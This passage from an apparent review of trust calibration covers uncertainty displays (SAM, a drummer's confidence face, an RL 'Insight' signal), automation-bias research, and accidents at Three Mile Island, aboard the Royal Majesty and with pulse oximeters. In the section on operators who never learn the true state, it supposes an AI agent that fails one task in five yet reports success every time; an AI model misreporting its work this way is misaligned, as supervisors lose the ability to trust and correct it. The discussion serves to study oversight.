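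In this model, trusting a system means being able to predict it, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Someone who knows that SAM is always wrong in fog can predict it perfectly, and so trusts it in this sense, but will reject all its output about ships in fog. The model describes how people learn when to rely on a system, which supervisors need to learn, but the word "trust" can suggest approval when the model's meaning is closer to familiarity.

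Among students who heard the meaningless tone, the trust in SAM they reported on questionnaires did not correlate with how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice. A designer would therefore have needed a separate measure of performance to identify the students who were using SAM well.

Students could have predicted SAM's errors from the pictures alone, which is also a problem for the model's explanation of why the other two groups did worse. Carter and colleagues argue that the monotone and meaningless voices gave those students nothing with which to predict errors. SAM was right about 32 of the 48 near ships, including all 16 in clear weather and none of the 16 in fog, so it must have been right about all 16 in haze. By the same arithmetic, it was wrong about every distant ship in haze. A student could therefore have used SAM perfectly by accepting its advice in clear weather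 and on near ships in haze, and rejecting it otherwise.

Students in all three groups had been warned about haze, fog and distance, and they got feedback after every ship. Most of those without a meaningful tone still did not use this rule consistently, because otherwise their d′ would have been much higher. So the tone may have helped more by making information easy to use while looking at a ship than by adding information. That would be a good argument for affective displays. It also suggests that the other students might have caught up if they had been told the rule.

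### If the tone were sometimes wrong

The meaningful tone was always accurate because the researchers knew the right answers and could attach a rising tone to every error and to nothing else. They also told students in this group what the tones meant and made them practise until they could tell the two apart. A student could have ignored the ships and scored perfectly by listening for a rising tone. The experiment therefore shows how well people can use a perfect signal that they have learned to read, but the signal from a real system would be much less reliable.

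A real system has to estimate its own chance of error, and the estimate will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the voice used only falling tones for 80% of SAM's right advice, and for 20% of its wrong advice as well. A student who followed the tone and nothing else would have

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.68

This is lower than the 2.06 students achieved with the monotone. To match the monotone group, the tone would have to be right about 85% of the time. A sensible person would combine the tone with what they could see, and might do better than with either alone. But people who had learned that the tone was dependable might well stop looking at the ships, and then a tone that was right 80% of the time would make them worse at the job and more confident.

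An experiment could test this by making the tone wrong on some trials after students had got used to it. It could also skip the training for some students. Designers choose a questioning tone because people are supposed to understand it naturally, but Carter and colleagues did not test whether anyone would understand it without instructions.

### A shrugging cartoon and an uncertain drummer

Cars that drive themselves part of the time also need to show uncertainty, because the driver may have to take over. In 2013, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tried a cartoon character that shrugged when the automation was uncertain. According to Carter and colleagues, drivers with the character trusted the car more, relied on it more appropriately and responded faster than drivers without it.

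The drivers who saw the shrug also received information that the others did not. The result therefore supports telling drivers about uncertainty, but it does not show that a cartoon person does this better than an amber light would. Carter and colleagues interpret it the same way. Their own experiment does not settle the comparison either, because no group saw SAM's uncertainty as a plain symbol or a number.

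In *In a Silent Way*, McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) tested a deliberately false display, which is more unusual. They built an AI drummer that improvised with a human musician and showed its confidence as a simple cartoon face. The face smiled, opened its eyes wide and looked at the musician when confidence was high, and frowned and looked away when it was low. The software calculated confidence from the probabilities it gave to the drum patterns it might play next.

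Seven experienced musicians each played four three-minute sessions with the drummer. The face was truthful in one session, inverted in another, so that it smiled when confidence was low, and blank in the other two. After each session, the musicians answered questions about *flow*, the feeling of being fully absorbed and in control. Their flow scores averaged 4.00 out of 5 with the truthful face, 3.74 with the blank one and 3.57 with the inverted one.

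McCormack and colleagues report that the difference between the truthful and inverted faces was significant at the 99% level, but the individual scores they publish do not support this. Three of the seven musicians did not report more flow with the truthful face, and a paired t-test on the seven differences gives t ≈ 1.4, below the value of about 2.4 needed for significance at even the 95% level. The averages are in the hoped-for order, but with only seven musicians this could easily be chance.

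In a second test, 96 online listeners heard three pairs of recordings of one of the researchers playing saxophone. In each pair, one recording was made with the truthful face and the other with the inverted face. Listeners judged the recording made with the truthful face to be better balanced between saxophone and drums 55% of the time overall. This difference is modest, and the number of listeners does not make up for having only three pairs by one player. The saxophonist did not know during a session which face was in use, which removes one source of bias.

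The larger limitation for supervision is that the musicians reported flow, which is about how absorbing the session felt. A musician could enjoy playing with a face that conveyed nothing useful, so these reports do not show whether the musicians could tell when the drummer was about to play something unsuitable, or whether they noticed that the inverted face was false.

The drummer also shows how confidence can differ from quality. Most of the time steps in the training data were silent, so the software soon learned to keep its measured error low by predicting silence. The researchers corrected this by giving silence less weight. Without the correction, the drummer might have been highly confident while playing nothing, and a face that accurately displayed its confidence would have smiled throughout.

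### An "Aha!" for learning robots

A more recent proposal, for robots that use *reinforcement learning*, takes an affective signal directly from the learning calculations. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that earn higher rewards. People often teach such robots by watching them and giving feedback. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined 816 statements from an earlier study about how such agents seemed to learn. Observers often mistook exploration for random movement and concluded that the agent was not learning. A teacher who believes this may interrupt useful practice.

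The proposed remedy is a signal named "Insight", meant to let a teacher see moments when the robot has learned something. It uses the *temporal-difference error*, which measures how far the result of an action differs from what the program expected:

δ = r + γQ′ − Q

Here r is the reward just received, Q is the total future reward that the program had expected from the action, and Q′ is what it expects from its next action. The factor γ, which was 0.95 in the test, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. Insight is the average size of the last N errors, ignoring whether they were positive or negative:

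Insight at step t = (|δ at t−1| + |δ at t−2| + … + |δ at t−N|) ÷ N

Averaging keeps a brief error on display long enough for a person to see it. Hilpert and colleagues drop the error's sign because they want teachers to see how much the program has learned, and it can learn as much from a result that is worse than expected as from one that is better.

They tested the signal with a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 64 squares, using a window of 5 steps. The robot earned 0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt and 1.0 for reaching the exit, and lost 1.0 for breaking a vase. In five simulated runs of 300 attempts each, Insight was high early, before the robot's rewards had visibly improved, then faded in waves as its behaviour settled. While fading, Insight still appeared on squares without rewards, because the program was still learning which earlier moves led to rewards.

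The signal therefore followed the error as intended. No person watched it, so the test did not measure whether teachers would understand it or teach better with it. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge this and present the work as a foundation for experiments with teachers.

Those experiments could have an unwelcome result, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the robot has just started and every Q is zero, so each error equals the reward. Cleaning a patch of dirt gives an error of 0.5, which adds 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 to Insight for the next five steps. Breaking a vase gives an error of −1.0, whose absolute value adds 1.0 ÷ 5 = 0.2. The robot therefore displays twice as much "insight" when it breaks a vase as when it cleans a patch of dirt, and as much as when it reaches the exit.

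The imbalance grows with practice. The program in the test corrected a tenth of each error, so if nothing else changes, each visit to the same dirt produces an error 10% smaller than the last. After ten visits, the next one adds only about 0.035. A second vase breakage still adds 0.18, and because the robot learns to avoid vases, it rarely gets the practice that would shrink this error. Vases produced the highest average Insight in the simulations. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma, though they warn against taking the word literally, and suggest that it could help a teacher understand why a robot avoids part of a room. That might be useful, but a teacher who expects an "Aha!" would probably take a high reading as a good sign.

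The signal can also appear when no learning occurs, because the formula uses the size of the error whether or not the program corrects it. If a fault prevented the robot from updating its expectations, each patch of dirt would keep producing an error of 0.5 and the same 0.1 of Insight. The signal is meant to reassure teachers who think a working robot is not learning. Here it would reassure them falsely, and they could detect the fault only by noticing that the signal did not fade. Multiplying each error by the fraction that the program corrects would avoid this problem, and keeping the error's sign would distinguish a broken vase from a clean floor.

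Hilpert and colleagues recognise that people may read too much into simulated feelings, so they base the signal on the program's actual learning calculations. This makes the number faithful to those calculations, but it doesn't ensure that the number means what an emotional label suggests. The number measures surprise. A plain label such as "unexpected result" would be less appealing than "insight", but it would leave the teacher to find out whether the surprise was a good one.

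### Emotional wording in chatbots

Chatbots built on language models already use emotional language, which need not have been designed as a display. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection, along with replies to 100 prompts written for the study to draw out humanlike behaviour. It sorted the humanlike behaviours it found into 17 kinds, including simulated enthusiasm ("Glad you enjoyed it!"), empathy and references to thinking. The paper warns that users may take such wording as a sign of real emotion or intent and trust the system too much.

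Their study classifies wording, but it did not test whether the wording corresponds to anything inside the model, or how it affects a person's judgement of the model's work. They obtained some of the replies by asking the model to play a role, such as a child on Christmas morning, and describe the joy. A model can write joyfully because a user has asked it to, so a cheerful report from an AI agent may reflect the style of its instructions more than how the task went. SAM's rising tone was useful because somebody had tied it to errors in the advice. An agent that writes "I'm a little unsure about this step" could be useful in the same way if its supervisor had evidence that such phrases appear more often before mistakes than before correct work.

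## Studies of how operators come to trust a display

Operators learn how far to trust a gauge or an autopilot partly from their own experience and partly from colleagues. A supervisor who reads "I'm a little unsure about this step" can learn how seriously to take the phrase in much the same way, by seeing many times what happens next. Studies of this learning often measure how much people trust a system but not whether it deserves that trust.

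### What trust rests on

Most later work starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They drew on research about trust between people and concluded that trust in a machine depends on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the machine does and how well it has done it. *Process* is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

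An operator may trust a tank's automatic level controller because the level has stayed in range for two years (performance), because she knows that the controller compares the two flows and adjusts a valve (process), or because the designers built it for plants like hers (purpose). She can also infer one of these from another. If she knows that the controller depends on the flow meters, she can expect it to do badly when a meter sticks, even if she has never seen that happen and could not have predicted it from the two good years alone.

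According to Lee and See, trust with several bases is more stable than trust with only one, which can be volatile. But stable trust can still be misplaced. An operator who can point to a good record, a plausible explanation and a careful designer may keep trusting a controller long after it develops a fault.

Lucas and colleagues write that people usually watch a stranger's behaviour before trusting him, but commonly assume that a new machine works perfectly and that its designers meant them no harm. The first error ends this blind faith. Later good performance can restore some trust, but not the original assumption.

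Experience with other machines matters too. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. They also cite research in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### Average trust and case-by-case trust

Besides calibration, Lee and See judge trust by its resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose a program that identifies ships is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog. If an operator rates her trust at 75 out of 100 in clear weather and 70 in fog, her trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

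*Specificity* is the degree to which trust varies from one function or moment to another. A pilot with high functional specificity may trust the autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts the lane-keeping system less as snow begins to cover the road markings.

An operator's rate of accepting advice can match the system's average reliability even if the operator can't tell right advice from wrong. Suppose 50 of a system's 100 pieces of advice are right. Ana accepts 50 pieces at random, so on average 25 of them are right. Ben also accepts 50, but 45 of them are right.

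| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Mistakes of either kind | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ben | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 | 10 | 2.56 |

Both operators accept half of the advice, and half of the advice is right, so a researcher who recorded only how often they accept it would call both perfectly calibrated. But Ana makes 50 mistakes, as many as she would make by accepting everything.

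With a better system, matching the average can be worse than accepting everything. Suppose that 90 of the 100 pieces are right and Ana accepts 90 at random. On average she accepts 9 of the 10 wrong ones and rejects 9 of the right ones, which makes 18 mistakes. If she had accepted them all, she would have made 10. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are.)

An operator whose acceptance rate equals the system's reliability could therefore be as good as Ben or as bad as Ana. To find out which, a researcher has to know which pieces of advice were right. Carter and colleagues knew this for every ship, so their experiment with SAM's inflected voice could show a real benefit. Even then, acceptance is only indirect evidence of trust. Lee and See point out that operators may leave a trusted system off when switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

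### Automation bias and complacency

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe *automation bias* as letting a machine's recommendation replace one's own vigilance and analysis. It does harm when the operator accepts a wrong recommendation without scrutiny. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* adds that people may defer to the machine even when contradictory evidence is available. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working well.

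Suppose software recommends opening a tank's inlet valve because the level is low, but a glass tube on the tank's side shows that it is nearly full. A complacent operator never looks at the tube, while one with automation bias may look at it and open the valve anyway. The distinction matters to designers because an extra source of evidence helps only an operator who will act on it. Lebiere and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation bias may harm performance more than complacency does.

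Complacency is also hard to identify from what people say about themselves. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire designed to measure how complacent people tend to be about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, and people with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, though they say this needs more investigation. The questionnaire may also have measured a favourable opinion of automation, which someone can hold while watching it closely.

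### Why rare failures teach so little

Lebiere and colleagues treat trust as ordinary learning from memory. In their model, a person remembers each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome. To make a new decision, the person recalls similar experiences and expects a similar outcome, with recent and frequent experiences counting most.

One study built a model using data from people who searched aerial images for a red circle. For each image, people chose whether an automated assistant or a human commander would point them to the circle. The assistant responded immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. After a series of these choices, the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to the ratings people gave.

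Apart from some random noise, the strength of a memory in the model is

strength = log(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

where each t is the time since one of the occasions that the memory records, and d sets how quickly memories fade.

A simplified calculation suggests how this affects an operator's expectation of rare failures. It sets d to 0.5, leaves out the noise, treats all occasions as alike, and weights the memories of success and failure by the sums inside the brackets. If a system fails on every hundredth use, the first failure carries about 5.4% of the total weight just after it happens, so the operator expects failures more than five times as often as they occur. After 99 more successes, its share has dropped to about 0.4%, less than half the true rate, so the operator is least wary when the next failure is due.

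Rare failures also give operators little chance to learn what the failures have in common. If the same system failed at random, once in 100 uses on average, an operator could use it 100 times and have a 37% chance of never seeing a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If she saw one failure, on a foggy night at the end of a long shift, she could not tell whether the fog, the hour or chance was responsible, whereas Ben had 50 pieces of wrong advice to learn from. An operator of a very reliable system may therefore have a sound idea of how often it fails without knowing when it is likely to fail.

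### Telling drivers how sure the car is

A display can make up for this lack of experience by showing when a failure is likely. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by giving some drivers a row of seven bars that showed the car's estimate of how well it could drive itself. These drivers trusted the car less than drivers without the bars did. They also took over faster, even though they spent longer on other tasks.

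The shrugging cartoon that Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested in the same year had the opposite effect on trust. According to *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers who saw it also had more time left before a collision when the automation failed and knew more about how the system could fail.

In both experiments, people handled takeovers better when they could see the car's uncertainty, but their trust fell with the bars and rose with the cartoon. A designer who aimed for higher trust ratings would have kept the cartoon and dropped the bars, even though both helped. The ratings may differ because a single number combines trust in the car's driving with trust in its reports about its driving. Seeing the bars fall could lower a driver's trust in the steering while raising their trust in the display.

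*Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* (Heesen and Baumann, 2013) compared drivers who received uncertainty information with drivers who had conventional alarms. It found that the drivers with uncertainty information understood the system better and adjusted their trust better.

If the bars are accurate, drivers can safely spend longer on other tasks and so get more out of an automated car. But if the car overestimates its own ability, the bars stay high as it approaches a failure, and drivers who have learned to depend on them are likely to be looking at something else.

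More recent experiments address a similar question about language models, which can express uncertainty in words. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, particularly when the answers came with explanations. The explanations raised people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's judgements of the answers became more accurate. An explanation seems to help people decide what to believe only if it indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong.

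### Rail signallers at work

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used people new to the system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British rail signallers who had each worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. This software sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers use experience to judge when to step in.

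A researcher watched 21 signallers at four control centres, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. Signallers doing almost identical work at the same desk differed widely, and time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% across all sessions. Each signaller also rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I trust ARS."

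Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who intervened little with those who intervened a lot, taking account of the desk each one worked at. Those who intervened less reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Laboratory studies had found that reliability and competence matter most to trust, but Balfe and colleagues propose that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work.

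That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the signallers largely agreed about competence. All of them thought that ARS performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. When everyone gives the same answer, it can't distinguish one group from another, even if competence strongly affects trust. The comparison also involved only 13 people. One signaller, observed at the same desk on two smooth days, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single session may be a poor guide to how a person works.

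Signallers who intervened little were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it doesn't indicate its next route. Some may have been thinking of using the keyboard to query the system. But people who are comfortable with a system may also come to feel informed by it.

The main gap on calibration is that Balfe and colleagues compared trust with the signallers' activity, not with how often ARS was right. They treat interventions as disuse, meaning a failure to use capable automation. But a signaller who steps in just before ARS holds up an express behind a slow goods train is trusting it as much as he should. One who rarely steps in may have learned which decisions to leave alone, or he may be allowing avoidable delays. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to work out what ARS would have done each time and how late the trains would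 have been.

### What people can report about their own trust

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea online, asking each to rate statements about one AI system they had used. The survey measured "trust calibration" only by asking people whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it, so it can't show whether their trust was in fact well calibrated. People who trusted their system more also considered their trust better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who considered their trust better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.60).

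Rehman says that this is self-assessed calibration, and that real calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs. Suppose two people each rate their trust 4 out of 5 and agree that it matches the system's performance, but one uses a system that is right 90% of the time and the other uses one that is right 50% of the time. Their answers are identical, so analyzing them could not reveal that one person is mistaken. The survey also did not record which kind of system each person had in mind.

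The link between trust and self-assessed calibration therefore has at least two explanations. People who trust a system may have watched it carefully and judged it well, or people who trust it too much may feel sure of themselves. Rehman also raises the second possibility, which is a concern with people who check the work of AI agents as well. The correlation between reliance and self-assessed calibration may come partly from asking about reliance twice, because one of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately."

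In this survey, trust was more closely related to perceived accuracy than to understanding, which seems to contradict the railway result. The two may be compatible, because Rehman's participants chose their own systems, which probably varied a lot in accuracy, whereas the signallers all judged the same software and mostly agreed about how good it was.

Ratings of trust can also depend on things unrelated to the machine. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 48 students did a 12-minute writing task meant to make them happy, angry or neutral. The students then rode in a simulated car while a small robot told them about events on the road. In one drive, everything the robot said was right, and in another, a third of it was wrong. *Affective trust*, which is trust based on an emotional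 bond, was higher only for happy students with the accurate robot. The experiment found no significant difference in *cognitive trust*, which is supposed to reflect evidence of ability. A questionnaire score that varies with mood, and may not fall when a robot is wrong a third of the time, is a poor substitute for a measure of reliability.

Researchers sometimes leave out the system's performance because it can be hard to define. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a program that advises power grid operators on how to prepare for the loss of a piece of equipment. They note that their trust questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which may differ from actual reliability. But a grid problem can have several good solutions, so they had no single right answer to compare the advice with.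 Instead, they added up how far each component of a simulated grid was outside its operating limits after the operator had acted, and counted the operator's changes. Only one person took part, so the study demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about operators' trust.

### When operators never learn the true state

In most laboratory studies, the experimenters know the right answer and can tell the participants. At work, operators may never learn it. If an AI agent summarises 200 contracts and nobody rereads them, its supervisor will not find out what the summary left out. Sometimes operators can see the outcome but cannot judge it. Balfe and colleagues use the word *faith* for operators' trust in automation that they cannot evaluate because it is more competent than they are.

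In the model Lebiere and colleagues describe, every memory includes an outcome. If the operator never learns the true outcome, he can only remember the apparent one. Suppose an agent fails at one task in five but reports success every time, and nobody checks. After 50 tasks, about 10 have failed, but the operator remembers 50 successes. Another 50 tasks would make him more confident, though he still wouldn't know about the failures.

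An operator who doesn't know the system's true state can still notice whether its reports are consistent with one another. If two reports contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But consistent reports can also be wrong, as when a tank gauge has a stuck float or an agent reports success whether or not it succeeded.

The supervisor can also notice how well the agent's reports read. Lee and See cite research in which people with dominant personalities tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this," while submissive people tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this." Neither wording makes the advice more likely to be right. A supervisor who relies on such impressions will trust an agent whose style suits him, and a developer could change that style without improving the agent's work.

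Reputation can be better evidence, because someone else may have checked the display. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job. That trust is reasonable when somebody has examined the engineers' work. But if 20 operators have watched the same display and none of them ever learned the true state of the system, their good opinion of the display isn't based on any check of its accuracy. A newcomer who hears that opinion from all 20 could easily mistake it for 20 separate confirmations.

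Checking only the reports that look odd can also mislead a supervisor. He will find errors in some of them and may conclude that bad work looks odd, but he can't learn how many of the reports that look fine are wrong, because he never opens them. If he instead checked 20 of the 200 summaries at random and found serious omissions in 4, he could estimate that roughly one in five had them, and the estimate would not depend on how convincing the summaries were.

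## Accidents and field measurements in which the display was wrong

A supervisor may never find out that a display was wrong, but investigators can compare the display with the equipment after an accident. They did so after a reactor at Three Mile Island overheated in 1979 and after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995. Hospitals don't need an accident to make a similar comparison, because they can check an oximeter's reading against a blood test.

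### A lamp that showed a command

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, the steam generators were no longer carrying away enough heat, so the reactor's cooling water warmed and expanded. When the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal, a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure.

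The valve should have closed a few seconds later, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. But the lamp depended only on the electrical signal to open the valve, so it went out when that signal stopped, whether or not the valve had closed.

The lamp correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's position. The two usually match. They differ only when the valve fails to respond, which is when an operator most needs to know its position. A switch on the valve itself would have shown that position, and U.S. regulators later required a direct indication.

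The operators had other evidence, but all of it was ambiguous or hard to see. Pressure kept falling, as it would with a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The operators feared overfilling and cut back the emergency cooling water. The pipe beyond the relief valve rose above 280 °F, and a plant procedure treated 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking into the pipe before the accident. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping steam were behind the main panels, out of the operators' sight.

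Individual alarms were also hard to notice. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration. Operators said a maintenance tag had covered an indicator lamp for a different valve, on the emergency feedwater line.

About two hours and twenty minutes after the relief valve opened, the crew closed a second valve in the same line, and the pressure began to recover. One operator later said they closed it because a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and they could think of nothing else to do. By then the reactor had lost more than a third of its cooling water. Years later, engineers who put cameras and probes into the reactor found that about half of the core had melted.

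### A ship 17 miles from its place on the map

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver, and a map on the radar screen showed the ship's progress. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna separated about an hour after departure.

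Without satellite data, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance the ship should have covered since, given its speed and heading. It does not allow for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot kept treating these estimates as satellite positions, so the map showed the ship within 200 metres of its track while an easterly wind carried it west.

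At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the NTSB put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The receiver did signal the change by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. But the letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had left it unused.

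The receiver also marked its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read those marks, because the company expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or stop sending. The receiver's manufacturer had assumed that any autopilot would check the marks. The industry standard that both companies used had no label for a position found by dead reckoning in this kind of receiver, so the data still carried the label for GPS.

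### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had an alarm meant to catch bad positions. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning, compared this with the receiver's position, and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations had the same inputs for speed and heading, so they agreed. The 17-mile error had built up over about 33 hours, at an average of roughly half a mile an hour:

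receiver's position − autopilot's position ≈ 0

ship's true position − receiver's position ≈ 0.5 mile × hours since the cable parted

After ten hours, the ship would have been about 5 miles off its track, and the alarm would still have been comparing two nearly identical wrong positions. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand each hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so their chart agreed with the map on the screen.

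The officers had learned from earlier failures to depend on the alarm. Interference or an obstructed antenna had sometimes made the GPS position jump, which usually set off the alarm and made the map move erratically. The officers called this "chopping". When the map was steady and no alarm sounded, the GPS therefore seemed to be working. The owner had moved the antenna a few months earlier to reduce chopping, and the NTSB could not establish whether someone later damaged the exposed cable by tripping over it or in some other way.

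All the officers said they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant but had not seen the letters on this voyage. Yet between them they must have read coordinates from that small screen about thirty times, so it is hard to blame one careless person. People who want a number can evidently read it repeatedly without noticing a label that means they shouldn't use it.

### Evidence the officers had

The ship carried a second receiver, Loran-C, which found the ship's position from radio stations on land. It was working, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The officers expected the two receivers to agree to within about a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the U.S. coast. If they had compared the two positions regularly, they should have seen the gap grow. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time, and the officer on duty that evening considered Loran-C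 a backup in case GPS failed.

An automatic recorder on the rear wall of the bridge printed the course and speed it got from the GPS receiver. From the time the cable parted, it recorded courses of 197° and 0° and a speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was steering about 336° and averaging nearly 19 knots over the voyage. Investigators used the printout to time the failure, but nobody seems to have looked at it during the voyage.

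The first landmark was a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but the map showed the ship on track, so he thought he didn't need to. The NTSB believes he had probably seen a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The radar was independent evidence, but he interpreted it using the map he should have been checking.

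The next officer never saw the second buoy. He told the captain that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track." He did nothing when lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights high up, and finally blue and white water ahead. A shallow-water alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at the harbour setting, which in effect turned it off. The captain discovered the error after the ship swerved, when he ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

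The NTSB blames the officers' overreliance on the automation, the owner's poor training, the design of the bridge equipment, and the officer's failure to act on what the lookouts reported. The officer's misconduct in falsely reporting the buoy does not fully explain the accident, because the ship had already been drifting off course for about 31 hours when he came on duty that evening, and two other officers and the captain had also missed the error.

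### Oximeters that read too high on darker skin

Skin pigment can make a pulse oximeter's estimate of oxygen saturation wrong, which makes both the displayed number and the tone wrong. Staff can check the estimate independently with a sample of arterial blood, but they cannot take one from every patient every few minutes.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared arterial samples that hospitals had already taken with oximeter readings taken within 10 minutes of each sample. For readings of 92–96%, which would reassure many clinicians, the study counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%.

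| Patients | Black patients: low oxygen missed | White patients: low oxygen missed |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital in Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The miss rate was about three times as high for Black patients in both groups of hospitals. These percentages apply only to readings of 92–96% in patients who needed an arterial sample, not to everyone who wears an oximeter. The study classified patients by race and did not measure their skin tone.

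HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) describes a British study that tested five fingertip oximeters on more than 900 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units and measured their skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. Across more than 11,000 measurements, all five devices gave higher oxygen readings on darker skin, by an average of up to 1.5 percentage points, and missed low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin.

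A simplified calculation shows how an average error of 1.5 points could matter. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%, which is dangerously low, and the oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the errors average zero, the oximeter will read 92% or more only when an error is at least two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2.3% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, 1.4 standard deviations are enough, and this happens about 8.1% of the time. The patient is then more than three times as likely to get a reassuring reading.

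The studies show that clinicians get less reliable information about some patients than about others, and that they cannot tell this from a single reading. Neither study shows how many patients were harmed. A doctor who sees a reading of 93% may still give oxygen because the patient is struggling to breathe.

### How an average hid the error

Researchers did not discover the problem in 2020. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the first reports of it came out nearly 40 years ago. One reason it could persist is the way manufacturers describe accuracy. They usually report a single figure, the root mean square error, which combines the average error with the spread of errors around it:

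root mean square error = √(average error² + spread²)

Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on 100 people, taking the same number of readings from each. For the 85 people with light skin, the average error is zero and the spread is 2 points, so the combined figure is 2.0. For the 15 people with dark skin, the spread is also 2 points, but the readings are on average 1.5 points too high, so the combined figure is 2.5. The figure for all 100 is √(0.85 × 2.0² + 0.15 × 2.5²), or about 2.1. This is within the 3% level in the international standard, although the oximeter misleads clinicians about patients with dark skin.

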